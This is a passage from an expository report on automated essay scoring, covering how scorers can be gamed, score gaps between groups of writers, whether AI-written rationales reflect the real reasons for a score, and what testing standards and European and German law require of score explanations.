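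Human raters face a similar problem. Perelman cites a 1983 account of placement essays at Brooklyn College, in which readers found a batch that all used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. The students had apparently learned that coherence counts and copied its outward signs. The readers noticed the pattern, but a program that counts linking words would have raised the essays' scores.

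The case for disclosure is stronger, because secrecy leaves the weak feature in the formula and gives honest candidates a false account of their scores. Secrecy is easiest to defend for details that no candidate needs, such as the exact point at which a filter flags an essay. Test makers also keep questions secret before an examination, and this does not mislead anyone about what the examination measures.

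Before publishing a reason, a developer can test how easy it is to exploit by making the laziest change that addresses it in a few hundred essays, then having both the program and human raters score the results. If the reason is "too many spelling errors", correcting the spelling should raise both scores, and the developer can safely publish it. But if repeating sentences to address "too short" raises the program's score and lowers the raters', the developer needs to fix the program.

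Developers need to run this test on their own program. Cahill and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Higgins and Heilman that simulated several tricks on three open-source scorers of short answers. The tricks worked much more easily on some scorers than on others, and the scorers' designs alone did not show which ones were vulnerable. If a developer cannot repair the scorer in time, it is better to give the score without a reason than to invent a more respectable reason.

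## Group differences that the explanation does not mention

A scoring program that overrates long essays can favour people who aren't trying to exploit it. If one country's schools teach students to write at length, candidates from that country will gain on average, and their feedback may praise their organization or vocabulary rather than their length. Testers look for such effects by comparing the program's scores with human raters' scores for the same essays, one group of writers at a time. If the program scores only one group much higher or lower than the raters do, some feature of that group's essays affects the program's scores differently from the raters'. Feedback that reads like a rater's comments is unlikely to mention that feature.

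### Measuring the gap within a group

The standardized mean difference (SMD) expresses the gap between the program's average score and the raters' average in standard deviations:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\text{program's average} - \text{raters' average}}{\sqrt{(\text{SD}_{\text{program}}^2 + \text{SD}_{\text{raters}}^2)/2}}$$

The two means and two standard deviations in the SMD all come from the same group's essays. Ramineni, Williamson and Weng (2014), in *Understanding Average Score Differences Between e-rater® and Humans*, used GRE essays from 2009 and 2010. On the "issue" task, 4,005 essays from mainland China averaged 3.41 from e-rater (standard deviation 0.76) and 2.96 from the raters (standard deviation 0.58). Dividing the 0.45-point gap by the combined standard deviation, 0.676, gives an SMD of 0.67. (ETS printed 0.68, probably from unrounded figures.) Some researchers divide by the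 raters' standard deviation alone, which would give 0.78, so a tester should state which version was used.

| Group (issue task) | Essays | Raters' average | E-rater's average | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | .68 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | .09 |
| Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 | .02 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −.06 |
| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 | −.04 |
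| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −.09 |
| Hispanic | 5,401 | 3.72 | 3.68 | −.05 |

A positive SMD means that e-rater gave the higher scores. The heading in the published table reverses this, but the table's numbers follow the same order as those given here.

The table also shows why a raw gap between two groups is not by itself evidence that a program is biased. E-rater's averages for White and African American candidates differ by 0.51 points, but the raters' averages already differ by 0.47, so e-rater added only 0.04. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* suggests that similar gaps in the raters' scores for ASAP 2.0, the collection of school essays that Rangel and Davalos used, may reflect unequal schooling as well as any bias among the raters.

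An SMD of zero doesn't prove that a program is fair, either. A program trained on biased ratings could reproduce the bias exactly. A program could also score half of a group's essays a point too high and the other half a point too low, and the errors would cancel in the average.

### E-rater and essays from mainland China

A 1999 ETS study found that e-rater gave native speakers of Chinese higher scores than human raters did, and gave native speakers of Arabic and Spanish lower ones. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2014) summarizes a study, first published in 2012, that used a newer version of e-rater and about 3,000 essays for each of the GRE's two writing tasks.

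For most groups, e-rater and human raters gave almost identical average scores. The main exception was essays from mainland China, which averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from human raters on the issue task. On that task, e-rater's scores correlated more highly with one human rater's scores than a second human rater's did, in every gender and ethnic group. On the other task, in which candidates analyze someone else's argument, African American candidates averaged about 3.1 from e-rater and 3.3 from human raters.

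Bridgeman and colleagues thought the gap for mainland China had a cultural cause, because it did not appear in Taiwan, where candidates speak the same language. They suggested that coaching schools in mainland China encourage candidates to memorize long passages of generic, grammatical text, which human raters mark down as off-topic but e-rater does not recognize. The smaller gap on the argument task, where memorized passages are harder to fit in, supports this suggestion. But they did not measure how much memorized text the essays contained.

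Ramineni, Williamson and Weng compared the essays' features instead. On the issue task, candidates from mainland China wrote longer essays than the average candidate, with higher values for organization and vocabulary but more errors in grammar, usage and mechanics. These errors seem to conflict with the idea that candidates memorized grammatical text, although an essay could combine memorized paragraphs with the candidate's own faulty sentences. If memorized text is the cause, ETS needs to detect it, and it has built software that looks for passages shared between candidates. If the cause is rather that the formula gives too much credit for length, ETS needs to change the formula.

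Five expert raters then rescored 403 of the essays on which e-rater and the original raters had disagreed most. The researchers concluded from this review that e-rater was too lenient on language errors, overvalued length and occasionally undervalued content. Because these were extreme cases, they are better for suggesting causes than for measuring each cause's effect. Excessive credit for length also cannot explain all the group differences. On the argument task, e-rater gave lower scores than human raters did to candidates from Taiwan and to African American candidates, and the researchers do not identify a cause for either group.

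In their full report on this research, *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, Ramineni and Williamson (2018) add that raters seemed to apply conditional rules, whereas e-rater sums weighted features. Suppose a rater's rule is that an essay whose errors obscure the meaning cannot score above 3. A long, well-organized essay with many such errors gets a 3 from the rater. In a weighted sum, the credit for length and organization can outweigh the errors, so e-rater might give the same essay a 4. The comment "Frequent errors obscure your meaning" accurately describes the essay and explains the rater's 3, but it does not explain e-rater's 4. A candidate who read it would not guess that length had made up for the errors.

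At the time, ETS used e-rater on the GRE only to check the human raters, and reported scores based on human judgments alone. Bridgeman and colleagues saw the gap as a reason to continue this practice. Under the later rule that Perelman quotes, ETS averaged the human and e-rater scores when they were close, so half of a small gap could affect the candidate's reported score.

### Language models and the writer's first language

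In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) tested a version of Gemma 3 that had learned to score from 480 essays. The model scored 12,100 other TOEFL essays, 1,100 from each of 11 first-language groups, and agreed fairly well with the raters (quadratic weighted kappa of .702). The developers had trained it to output only a number, so any reason given for its scores would have to come from another source.

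The public collection gives the raters' scores only as low, medium or high. Within each of these bands, Gemma gave higher scores to writers whose first language was German, French, Italian or Spanish than to writers whose first language was Chinese, Japanese or Korean. The European-language writers led by 0.21 points among essays rated low, 0.33 among those rated medium and 0.30 among those rated high. The number of training essays from each group did not explain the difference. Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers (56 and 52), but Gemma's scores were below average for Korean speakers and above average for Spanish speakers.

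Gayed cannot decide between two explanations. Gemma may be biased, or the German writers in a band may really write better than the Japanese writers in it. The second is possible because each band covers a range of scores, such as 4.0 to 5.0 for the high band. Some of the published figures support this second explanation. The offset in the table is the group's average distance from the band's average, in standard deviations.

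| First language | Essays rated high by people | Gemma's offset within bands |
|---|---|---|
| German | 61.2% | +.55 |
| Hindi | 58.4% | +.29 |
| French | 41.8% | +.32 |
| Italian | 28.5% | −.01 |
| Chinese | 25.0% | −.23 |
| Korean | 23.0% | −.34 |
| Japanese | 17.1% | −.34 |

Across all 11 languages, the two columns correlate at .94. An accurate scorer would produce much the same pattern. In a group of mostly strong writers, those in any band will tend to be near its top, and those whom the raters mistakenly placed too low will raise the group's average further. The offsets also follow the groups' overall results more closely than they follow geography, since Hindi speakers gained almost as much as French speakers and Italian speakers gained nothing.

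Comparing averages over all of a group's essays avoids this problem. If low, medium and high count as 0, 1 and 2, Gayed's percentages limit how far Gemma's average could be from the raters'. For Japanese speakers, Gemma's average was between .06 below and .04 above the raters'. For German speakers it was at most .06 above, and for Chinese speakers between .14 below and about equal. These ranges are consistent with either almost no bias or some bias, especially against Chinese speakers.

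There is better evidence that a different model scored German speakers too high. Gayed cites a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu, who compared a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 with raters on 880 essays from the same collection. The model gave higher scores than the raters did to all four groups in the study, and the difference was largest for German speakers (SMD = +.29). The comparison covered all of each group's essays, so it does not have the problem with bands.

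### A penalty that may come from the top of the scale

In 2024, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o score 13,121 essays by US students in grades 8 to 12, without telling it the students' ethnicity. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news organization, GPT-4o gave an average score of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 6, while human raters gave 3.7. GPT-4o scored White, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower than the raters did, and Asian American students about 1.1 points lower (3.2 instead of 4.3). Johnson and Zhang did not know why the difference was larger for Asian American students.

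Part of the reason may be that GPT-4o almost never gives top marks. It gave only three essays a 6, while the raters gave 732. Giving so few 6s lowers scores most for whichever group earns the most of them, and Asian American students had the highest average from the raters. This would not fully explain the difference, because a lack of high scores should also lower other groups' scores by different amounts if their averages differ. A tester could compare Asian American students with other students whose essays got the same human score but, as with Gayed's bands, this can make an accurate scorer seem to favour the stronger group.

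If this is the cause, ordinary feedback would not reveal it. Suppose the raters would give an essay a 6, but the program gives it a 4 with the comment "vary your sentence structure". The student will look for a fault in the sentences, but the essay may have lost two points mainly because the program rarely scores any essay above 4.

A gap found in one scoring program is also weak evidence that another program has the same gap. The Hechinger Report mentions a BERT-based scorer from a 2021 competition that gave Asian American students higher scores than human raters did on answers to reading questions.

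### A study that found almost no gaps

Some programs pass these comparisons. In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026) tested eight automated scorers for the TCF, a French test used for purposes such as immigration to Canada. They found no bias by gender, writing task or the language candidates used most in daily life, either in their main collection of 27,683 essays or in a smaller one of 961 essays, each scored by at least nine raters.

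They used three measures, which *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) also uses. Overall score accuracy measures whether the program's errors are larger for some groups, so it detects errors that cancel out in an average. Overall score difference measures whether the errors go in one direction for some groups. Conditional score difference measures whether candidates from different groups with the same human score get different scores from the program. Each is reported as the share of variation ($R^2$) that group membership explains.

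In the 791 essays on which two raters had disagreed by two levels, language of use explained up to 20% of the variation in the size of the errors, depending on the scorer. Each test run would have included only about 80 of these essays, so chance could account for much of that figure.

The measures can miss a gap that affects few people. Suppose that speakers of one language make up 2% of the candidates, and the program's errors put them half a standard deviation below everyone else. The group would explain only about 0.5% of the variation, because $R^2$ depends on the size of the group as well as the size of the gap:

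$$R^2 \approx 0.02 \times 0.98 \times 0.5^2 \approx 0.005$$

An SMD for that group alone would show the problem, as it did for mainland China.

Testers can also compare only the groups that somebody has recorded. Wilkens and colleagues examined individual essays with severe errors and found one whose writer had regularly typed "è" instead of "e". French readers could easily understand it, but the program could not process it correctly. The researchers suggest the cause may have been the keyboard or an eye condition that nobody had noted at registration. They also describe essays that people placed at level B1 for their fluency and syntax, but that the program placed two levels lower, at A1, because of misspellings. If people with dyslexia often write such essays, they could lose marks as a group without appearing in any comparison.

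The cause of a group's lower speech scores can be hard to identify even when the group is well recorded, because speakers of one first language may lose marks through the speech recognizer rather than the scoring formula. Running human transcripts through the program, as described earlier, shows how much of the gap comes from the recognizer.

### Different reasons for the same essay

Feedback can also change with what a program is told about the writer. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four language models comment on 600 persuasive essays by eighth graders. The models received each essay several times, sometimes with no description of the student and sometimes with a sentence such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student has a learning disability designation".

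The models' comments on the same essays changed with the description of the student. When the prompt described the student as an English learner, the models wrote more about spelling, verbs and apostrophes and less about evidence and reasoning. They also commented more on English when the student was labeled Hispanic, although that label doesn't indicate how well a student writes English. They praised Black students more, referred more often to personal experience and made fewer corrections. They addressed girls more emotionally, with remarks such as "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!"

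To measure these shifts, the researchers found the 20 words that most distinguished the comments for each description, then calculated how much of the feedback those words made up.

| Description added to the prompt | Share without a description | Share with the description |
|---|---|---|
| English learner | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% |
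| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 10.1% |

Some increase was inevitable because the researchers chose words that were more common in the same comments they then measured. Choosing the words from half of the essays and measuring them in the other half would have been safer, though with 2,400 comments for each description, the results would probably be similar. A bigger limitation is that the words depended on the topic. For descriptions of race and gender, only 24% to 38% of the leading words were the same for both essay topics. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are also no longer current.

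When the researchers gave the model only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan, the effects were smaller and less consistent. A school's program is more likely to receive a student's name than a statement of the student's race, but some learning platforms hold records of language status or disability and could pass them to the model.

Tan and colleagues did not ask for scores, so their study does not show that a description of the student would change a score. It does show a problem for any program that presents such comments as the reasons for a score. Suppose a separate scorer, which receives only the text, gives an essay a 3. The student reads that grammar held the essay back if the profile says "English learner", and that the evidence was thin if it doesn't. The essay may well have both faults, but the scorer produced the 3 in the same way both times, so the profile determined which fault the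 comments mentioned.

An English learner may benefit from more help with verbs, but that does not justify giving them a different explanation for the same score from the same scorer.

### Whether some groups get worse explanations

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, May 2026) examines whether language models explain decisions equally well to different groups. It covers hiring, medical, credit and legal decisions, but not essays. Veldanda wrote 80 pairs of cases that differed only in the person's name or another sign of gender, race, age or religion. Veldanda told five models the decision in each case, had them explain it, and compared the two explanations in each pair on eight measures, including length, tone and reading level.

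All eight measures showed statistically significant differences, but the test made this almost certain. Veldanda ignored the direction of each difference and tested whether its typical size was above zero. Any change in a prompt can alter a few words of the answer, so even two names from the same group would usually produce some difference. Comparing names within the same group would have shown how much of the variation was unrelated to group membership.

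The results that keep the direction of the difference are more informative but much weaker. Four of 25 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Explanations for women were on average 17 words longer than those for men and gave more separate reasons. Explanations for people with Muslim names gave fewer reasons than those for people with Christian names, though this result comes from only eight pairs of cases, each given to five models. Average differences by race and age on these measures were not significant.

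One of the eight measures is supposed to indicate faithfulness. Veldanda had each model justify the opposite decision as well, and calculated how different the two explanations were:

$$\text{proxy} = 1 - \text{similarity}(\text{explanation of the decision}, \text{explanation of the opposite decision})$$

A value near 0 is a bad sign, because it means the model wrote nearly the same text for a rejection as for an acceptance. But a high value doesn't show that the explanation is true, since a model can easily write different made-up reasons for each decision. Veldanda calls the measure a heuristic proxy and warns against treating it as direct evidence of faithfulness. The models in this study had not made the decisions, so they had no reasoning of their own to report.

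Telling two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain equally well to everyone, reduced the differences on this measure by 78% to 95%. Veldanda notes that the explanations may have become more consistent or just equally generic.

### From a gap in scores to a missing reason

To check whether a program's rationales leave out a group difference, a tester can start with the scores. For each group, the tester calculates the standardized mean difference (SMD) between the program's scores and the raters' scores, using all of the group's essays and preferably several raters per essay. Comparing the SMDs across groups shows whether the program is generally harsh or generous, as GPT-4o was, or treats one group differently.

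The tester next traces the gap to features. In an invented example, a program scores one group's essays an average of 0.40 points higher than the raters do, and has no average gap for other essays. The tester subtracts the rater's score from the program's score for every essay and runs a regression to see which features predict the difference. Each standard deviation of extra length adds 0.35 points to the difference, and the group's essays are 0.8 standard deviations longer than the others. Length therefore accounts for 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28 points of the gap. If vocabulary accounts for another 0.06 points, the remaining 0.06 are unexplained.

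Regression can attribute score differences to the wrong feature, because long essays may also contain memorized passages. The tester should therefore make two sets of altered copies of some of the group's essays. One set omits the passages that also appear in other candidates' essays, and the other omits the same number of words from elsewhere. New raters and the program then score both sets. If the program's scores fall equally in both, it was rewarding length. If they fall more in the set without the shared passages, it was giving those passages extra credit.

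Finally, the tester reads the rationales for the essays whose scores changed most. Suppose 70% of them praise the organization and 2% mention length. The 2% measures how often the rationales mention an influence that the tester has found by experiment, as the cue acknowledgment rate does for planted labels. The tester should also shuffle the paragraphs and score the essays again to check whether the praise for organization has any basis.

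If the program receives names or student records, the tester should swap them between copies of the same essay and compare the scores and rationales. If the score changes, the scoring is faulty. If only the rationale changes, the developer can generate it without the student's details and use those details, if at all, for separate advice.

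## What testing standards and law require of a score's justification

Suppose a program gives a university applicant's essay a 3 out of 6, the university rejects the applicant, and the applicant asks the testing company to justify the score. The company could defend its method by showing that the program scored thousands of other essays much as trained raters did. It could explain what a 3 means, including what writers at that level can usually do and how much the score might change on another day. Or it could say what in this essay led to a 3 instead of a 4.

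Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A company may have excellent evidence for its scoring method and still give an applicant a false reason for a score. It may also give the true reason, such as "your essay was too short," for a score that a better method would not have produced. Testing standards deal mainly with the method and the meaning of scores, while the law focuses more on what an individual candidate can demand.

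### Justifying the method

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* is the main professional code for testing in the United States, though it is not a law. AERA, APA and NCME, which are associations of educational researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists, publish it jointly. Testers in many other countries also use it.

Under Standard 4.19, developers of programs that score complex responses such as essays should document the characteristics of responses at each score level and the theory and evidence that support using the algorithm. *Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring* (Wood, Yao and colleagues, 2021), a review for the testing company ACT, quotes this standard and several related ones. Under Standard 6.8, developers should document the accuracy of computer scoring. Under Standard 3.8, they should collect evidence that the scores support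 the same interpretations for relevant groups of candidates, and the comment on that standard calls for a review of the algorithm for possible bias.

Copying the rubric into a manual would probably not satisfy Standard 4.19, because a rubric describes what an essay scored 3 should be like. A careful developer would also collect essays that the program scored 3 and describe those. If nearly all of them were 300 to 399 words long, with arguments of every quality, that description would reveal the length scorer from the earlier example without anyone reading its rationales.

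Wood and colleagues say a score that depends mainly on word count would be open to question. They also want developers to tell clients how they collected the training essays, how raters scored them, how they trained the program, and how they will combine its scores with human ones.

High agreement with human raters is not always good evidence for a scoring method. Wood and colleagues quote a 2002 paper by Yang and others, who warned that a program agreeing completely with a human rater may have copied that rater's errors and biases. They also describe a test that Powers, Escoffery and Duchnowski proposed in 2015, in which some raters read the essays slowly and carefully and others read them quickly. The method gains support if the program's scores correlate more strongly with the careful readers' scores, while a stronger correlation with the hasty readers' scores could mean the program is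 measuring whatever people notice at a glance.

An individual candidate can learn little from such evidence, as a review of the Duolingo English Test shows. *Analysis of the Scoring and Reliability for the Duolingo English Test* (2021) checks the test's documents against the Standards. It describes a task in which test takers complete words whose second halves are missing, with longer gaps counting for more, and reports a correlation of .90 between scores when people took the test twice. Someone with a low score could learn the scoring rule from this review, but not which gaps they lost points on.

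The 2014 edition of the Standards is still current, so developers who use language models have to apply rules that predate those models. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced who would revise that edition. At a session in 2026, AERA and NCME were still asking their members to comment on proposed changes, and *AI and the Future of Testing Standards* (Melconian, 2026) described the revision as unfinished in July. *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, reports that respondents asked for the revision to address AI and automation.

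### Published limits for agreement

The Standards do not specify how accurate a program must be. The best-known numerical limits come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer, who described ETS's practice in 2012. Wood and colleagues list these limits and two from other sources. The last column of the table applies them to the length scorer and the four invented essays from the earlier example.

| Check | Limit | Length scorer |
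|---|---|---|
| QWK between program and rater | At least .70 | .80 |
| Shortfall from the QWK between two raters | At most .10 | Needs a second rater |
| Standardized mean difference (SMD), all candidates | Between −.15 and .15 | 0 |
| SMD, any group of candidates | Between −.10 and .10 | Needs group data |
| Raters' standard deviation divided by the program's | Between 0.67 and 1.5 | 1 |
| Shortfall from two raters' rate of exact agreement | At most 5.125 percentage points | Needs a second rater |

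The length scorer passes every check that these data allow. Four essays are too few for a real evaluation, but real scorers have produced similar results. The BERT scorer that Wang and colleagues trained on TOEFL essays reached a QWK of .736, above the minimum of .70, although shuffling the sentences barely changed its scores. On ASAP 2.0, essay length alone reached .688, which is just under .70 but only .057 below the agreement between two human raters, within the permitted shortfall of .10.

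A program can pass either limit on QWK and fail the other. If two raters agree at .88 and a program agrees with them at .75, the program passes the fixed limit but fails the relative one, because it falls .13 short of the raters. If the raters agree only at .65, a program at .60 passes the relative limit but fails the fixed one. Williamson and colleagues pointed out that low agreement between raters puts a program at a disadvantage, because the human scores it has to match are then unreliable.

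The limit for groups would have flagged e-rater's scores for candidates from mainland China. Their SMD on the GRE issue task was .68, almost seven times the limit, while all the other groups in the earlier table were within it. A flag like this shows the developer which group's scores to investigate, but not whether memorized passages, length or something else caused the gap.

More recent ETS guidance relies less on fixed limits. McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues (2021), in *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring*, write that there is generally no single acceptable threshold. The right one depends on the test's design, the construct, the use of the scores and the harm that errors could do, and developers should justify their choice. The guide discusses a newer statistic, the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE):

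$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } (t - s)^2}{\text{variance of } t}$$

Here $s$ is the program's score for an essay and $t$ is the average score the essay would get from an unlimited number of raters. Nobody can observe $t$, but statisticians can estimate the PRMSE if some of the essays have scores from two or more raters. If $t$ has a variance of 1.0 and the average squared error is 0.2, the PRMSE is .80. Unlike QWK, it does not penalize a program for the inconsistency of individual raters. The guide has separate advice for values above .95, below .70 and in between.

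PRMSE corrects for random disagreement among raters, but not for any bias they share. If most raters lower their marks for organization when the spelling is poor, $t$ includes that halo effect, and a program that reproduces it gets a higher PRMSE.

### Justifying what the score means

The Standards treat validity as a property of an interpretation of scores for a particular use. Their first chapter, *Validity*, calls it incorrect to speak of "the validity of the test" without specifying an interpretation. For example, a writing score might predict university grades well without showing that low scorers would benefit from a remedial course, so a university that uses the score to assign students to one needs separate evidence that they do. Likewise, a school that turns scores from a practice program into course grades has to justify that use itself if the developer has not.

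Many researchers organize this evidence as a chain of inferences from the test's tasks to the use of its scores. *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* (Burstein, LaFlair and colleagues, 2024) lists six such inferences. The last column of the table gives a plausible result for the length scorer.

| Inference | What it claims | How the length scorer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Domain definition | The tasks represent the kind of language use the test is about | Well, because this depends on the tasks |
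| Evaluation | The scores reflect language ability | Apparently well, if the evidence is agreement with raters |
| Generalization | The scores are reliable | Well, if students write similar amounts each time |
| Explanation | The scores are attributable to the construct | Badly, because padding raises them |
| Extrapolation | The scores are related to other measures of language | Fairly well, if students who write more also get better grades |
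| Utilization | The scores are meaningful and useful for their purpose | Badly, once students learn to pad |

Strong evidence for one inference cannot make up for weak evidence for another. The *Validity* chapter likewise says that a strong correlation with job performance is ordinarily not enough to justify using an employment test. The length scorer might do well on agreement, reliability and predicting later grades and still fail on explanation. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (Burstein and LaFlair, 2024) connects Williamson and colleagues' criteria for automated scoring to the same chain of inferences.

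"Explanation" in this chain means the reason scores differ among all test takers, which should be that they differ in the ability the test measures. A developer could support that claim without giving any candidate a reason for their score. Burstein and colleagues, who work on the Duolingo test, treat the evaluation of a program's scoring features as evidence for this inference. They compare the features with what human scorers are supposed to consider, such as the relevance of the content and the coherence of the text.

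Faithful reasons for individual scores can still provide evidence for the explanation inference. If a tester finds what lowered the score of each of 500 essays, and it is usually length, the developer can hardly claim that the scores mainly reflect argument. With plausible but false rationales, the tester would see argument cited in every case and miss the problem.

The company also has to tell candidates what their scores mean. Gándara and Rick (2017), in *Empowering End Users to Evaluate Score Reports*, count at least 13 rules in the Standards that directly affect score reports. Under Standard 6.10, the company should describe in simple language what the test covers, what the scores represent, how precise they are and how people should use them. For schools, Standard 12.18 adds that reports should give the measurement error for each score. Gándara and Rick cite earlier research in which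 many reports left out the precision of the scores or even the purpose of the test.

Under Standard 1.14, the developer of a program that reports a separate mark for each criterion should show that the marks are distinct and reliable. This is hard to show for a language model, because it can print the same overall impression under several headings. The paired alterations described earlier, in which a tester worsens only the grammar or only the vocabulary, would be suitable evidence. Human raters' marks might not meet this standard either, given how much halo researchers have found in them.

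### Whether any standard requires a faithful reason

None of these rules explicitly requires the reason given to a candidate to be the actual reason for the score. Standard 1.12 comes closest. Under this standard, developers should provide evidence for any statements about how scorers work that they include in their argument for a test. The *Validity* chapter says that if judges are supposed to apply particular criteria, it is important to check whether they are "in fact, applying the appropriate criteria" and not responding to something irrelevant, such as handwriting.

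The chapter discusses human judges, but the same rule can reasonably cover a program. If a company's case for trusting its scores includes the advertised claim that its AI "evaluates your organization, evidence and language", the company should have evidence that making an essay's organization worse lowers its score. But a company that relies only on agreement with raters, and says nothing about how its program reaches a score, has made no claim that Standard 1.12 would require it to prove.

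Two reporting standards apply more directly to comments that a program writes. Standard 6.11 covers automatically generated interpretations of test performance, a description that fits a language model's sentence about why an essay received a 3 well. The "sources, rationale, and empirical basis" of these interpretations should be available, and the developer should describe their limitations. In education, Standard 12.19 requires a rationale and supporting evidence for recommendations about instruction.

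These rules require different evidence for advice and for reasons. A study in which students who practised linking their paragraphs wrote better essays could support the advice "practise linking your paragraphs", whatever had determined their scores. The explanation "weak links between paragraphs lowered your score" needs evidence from the scorer itself.

A company could comply with Standard 6.11 and still give candidates false reasons. It could state in its technical manual that a language model writes the comments after seeing the essay and the score, and that nobody has tested whether the comments explain the score. That would honestly disclose a serious limitation, but few candidates read technical manuals, so the statement would be much more useful next to the comments.

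Candidates also have modest rights under professional codes. *Rights and Responsibilities of Test Takers*, published by ASHA, a US association for speech and hearing professionals, entitles people to an explanation of their results in commonly understood terms. They may also raise concerns about the results and learn the procedure for handling those concerns. An applicant could receive a clear explanation under this code and still have no way to check whether it was true.

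International guidance has similar limits. Burstein and colleagues distinguish guidelines, which make high-level recommendations, from standards, which set out practices people can carry out. They class the 2022 guidance from the International Test Commission (ITC) and the Association of Test Publishers (ATP) as guidelines. Two older documents are more specific. The 2013 best practices from the ATP and US state school officers say that AI scoring should meet the same standards of accuracy and reliability as human scoring of the same type of question. The ITC's guidelines on quality control, which Gándara and Rick reproduce in part, recommend interviews and think-aloud studies with test takers to make explanations of scores understandable. Such studies can show that candidates understand an explanation, but not that it gives the real reasons for the score.

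Even standards written for AI can leave this gap. The US standards agency NIST lists "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Duolingo developed four standards for its English test and compared them with NIST's list. Duolingo's standards cover validity and reliability, fairness, privacy and security, and accountability and transparency. The last calls for thorough documentation and explanations, but none is about explainability itself.

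*Principled Design of Interpretable Automated Scoring for Large-Scale Educational Assessments* (2025) proposes that interpretations of automated scores be faithful, grounded, traceable and interchangeable. To show that this is feasible, the researchers built a short-answer scorer that identifies explicit elements in a response, turns them into features that people can understand, and calculates the score from those features with a regression. A tester can therefore trace a reason back through the formula. Testing companies are not required to follow the proposal.

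### What European data protection law adds

In the European Union, candidates have legal rights and don't have to rely on professional courtesy. Nagl reviews the law as of October 2026, mainly for law examinations, but the EU rules apply to other tests too. A candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If a program writes a rationale about a candidate's essay and the company keeps it on file, that rationale is probably personal data too.

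Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, permitted by a law that includes safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. A score that decides university admission would probably have a significant enough effect, but a score on a practice essay probably would not.

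Article 22 can apply to a company that produces a score even when someone else makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on it. So if a testing company scores essays by program and a university rejects almost everyone below 4, the company could not safely argue that only the university makes decisions. Nagl adds that an examiner who adopts a model's grade as given also risks making a solely automated decision. Human involvement must be meaningful, though how much review is enough remains unsettled.

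Article 15 gives people a right to information about the logic of such decisions. In a 2025 case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled that a person can require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring that the stated reason be the real one. If one program calculated a score and a language model then wrote a plausible explanation of it, that explanation would not describe the procedure actually applied, even if it described the essay well.

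The ruling also indicates that it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough. This is close to a counterfactual test. If an essay scored 3, the company could tell the applicant that correcting the spelling would not have changed the score, but adding a second supporting example would have raised it to 4. The company can check both statements by running the program on the edited versions.

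This protection is weaker when a person makes the decision with a program's help. Suppose a program suggests a 3, and an examiner reads the essay, agrees and writes a reason. If the review was genuine, the decision is not solely automated, so the candidate would mainly have the examiner's reason to go on. But research that Nagl cites found that graders tend to give grades closer to one they have already seen. The examiner might have given a 4 without the suggestion, and would probably not mention its influence in the written reason, just as LLM judges seldom mentioned the labels that changed their verdicts.

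### The AI Act and its later start

The EU's AI Act covers decisions that a program and a person reach together. Under the Act, AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes are high-risk. Companies that provide them must manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, and ensure accuracy and robustness against manipulation. Schools and universities that use them must assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to intervene, keep the logs, and inform candidates. A public university must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using the system.

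Under Article 86, a candidate may demand an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. In the case of the examiner who saw a suggested 3, the university would have to tell the candidate about the suggestion. It is less clear how much the university must say about why the program suggested a 3. The statement "The program proposed a score and an examiner confirmed it" describes the program's role accurately but gives no reason for the proposed score. The duty to explain the decision's main elements should require more than that statement, but it does not set a test of whether the reasons given are the real ones.

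Candidates cannot rely on these duties yet. A reform called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties of providers and users of these systems to 2 December 2027, and Nagl's summary lists Article 86 among the duties that begin then. Until that date, the GDPR and national examination law provide most of the protection.

The Act does not cover systems developed and used only for scientific research, and a system might not count as high-risk if it only does preparatory work for a human examiner. Nagl thinks a program that proposes a grade is unlikely to qualify for this second exception, because the proposal shapes the decision. A program that only checks whether a file is complete would be more likely to qualify.

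### German examination law

German law protects candidates without testing whether an examiner's stated reasons are the real ones. Examinations that control entry to a profession affect the constitutional freedom to choose an occupation, so courts review how examiners grade them. Examiners have discretion over matters such as how persuasive or well structured an answer is, but a court can check whether they read the answer completely and correctly, applied the same standards to every candidate, and avoided contradictions and improper considerations.

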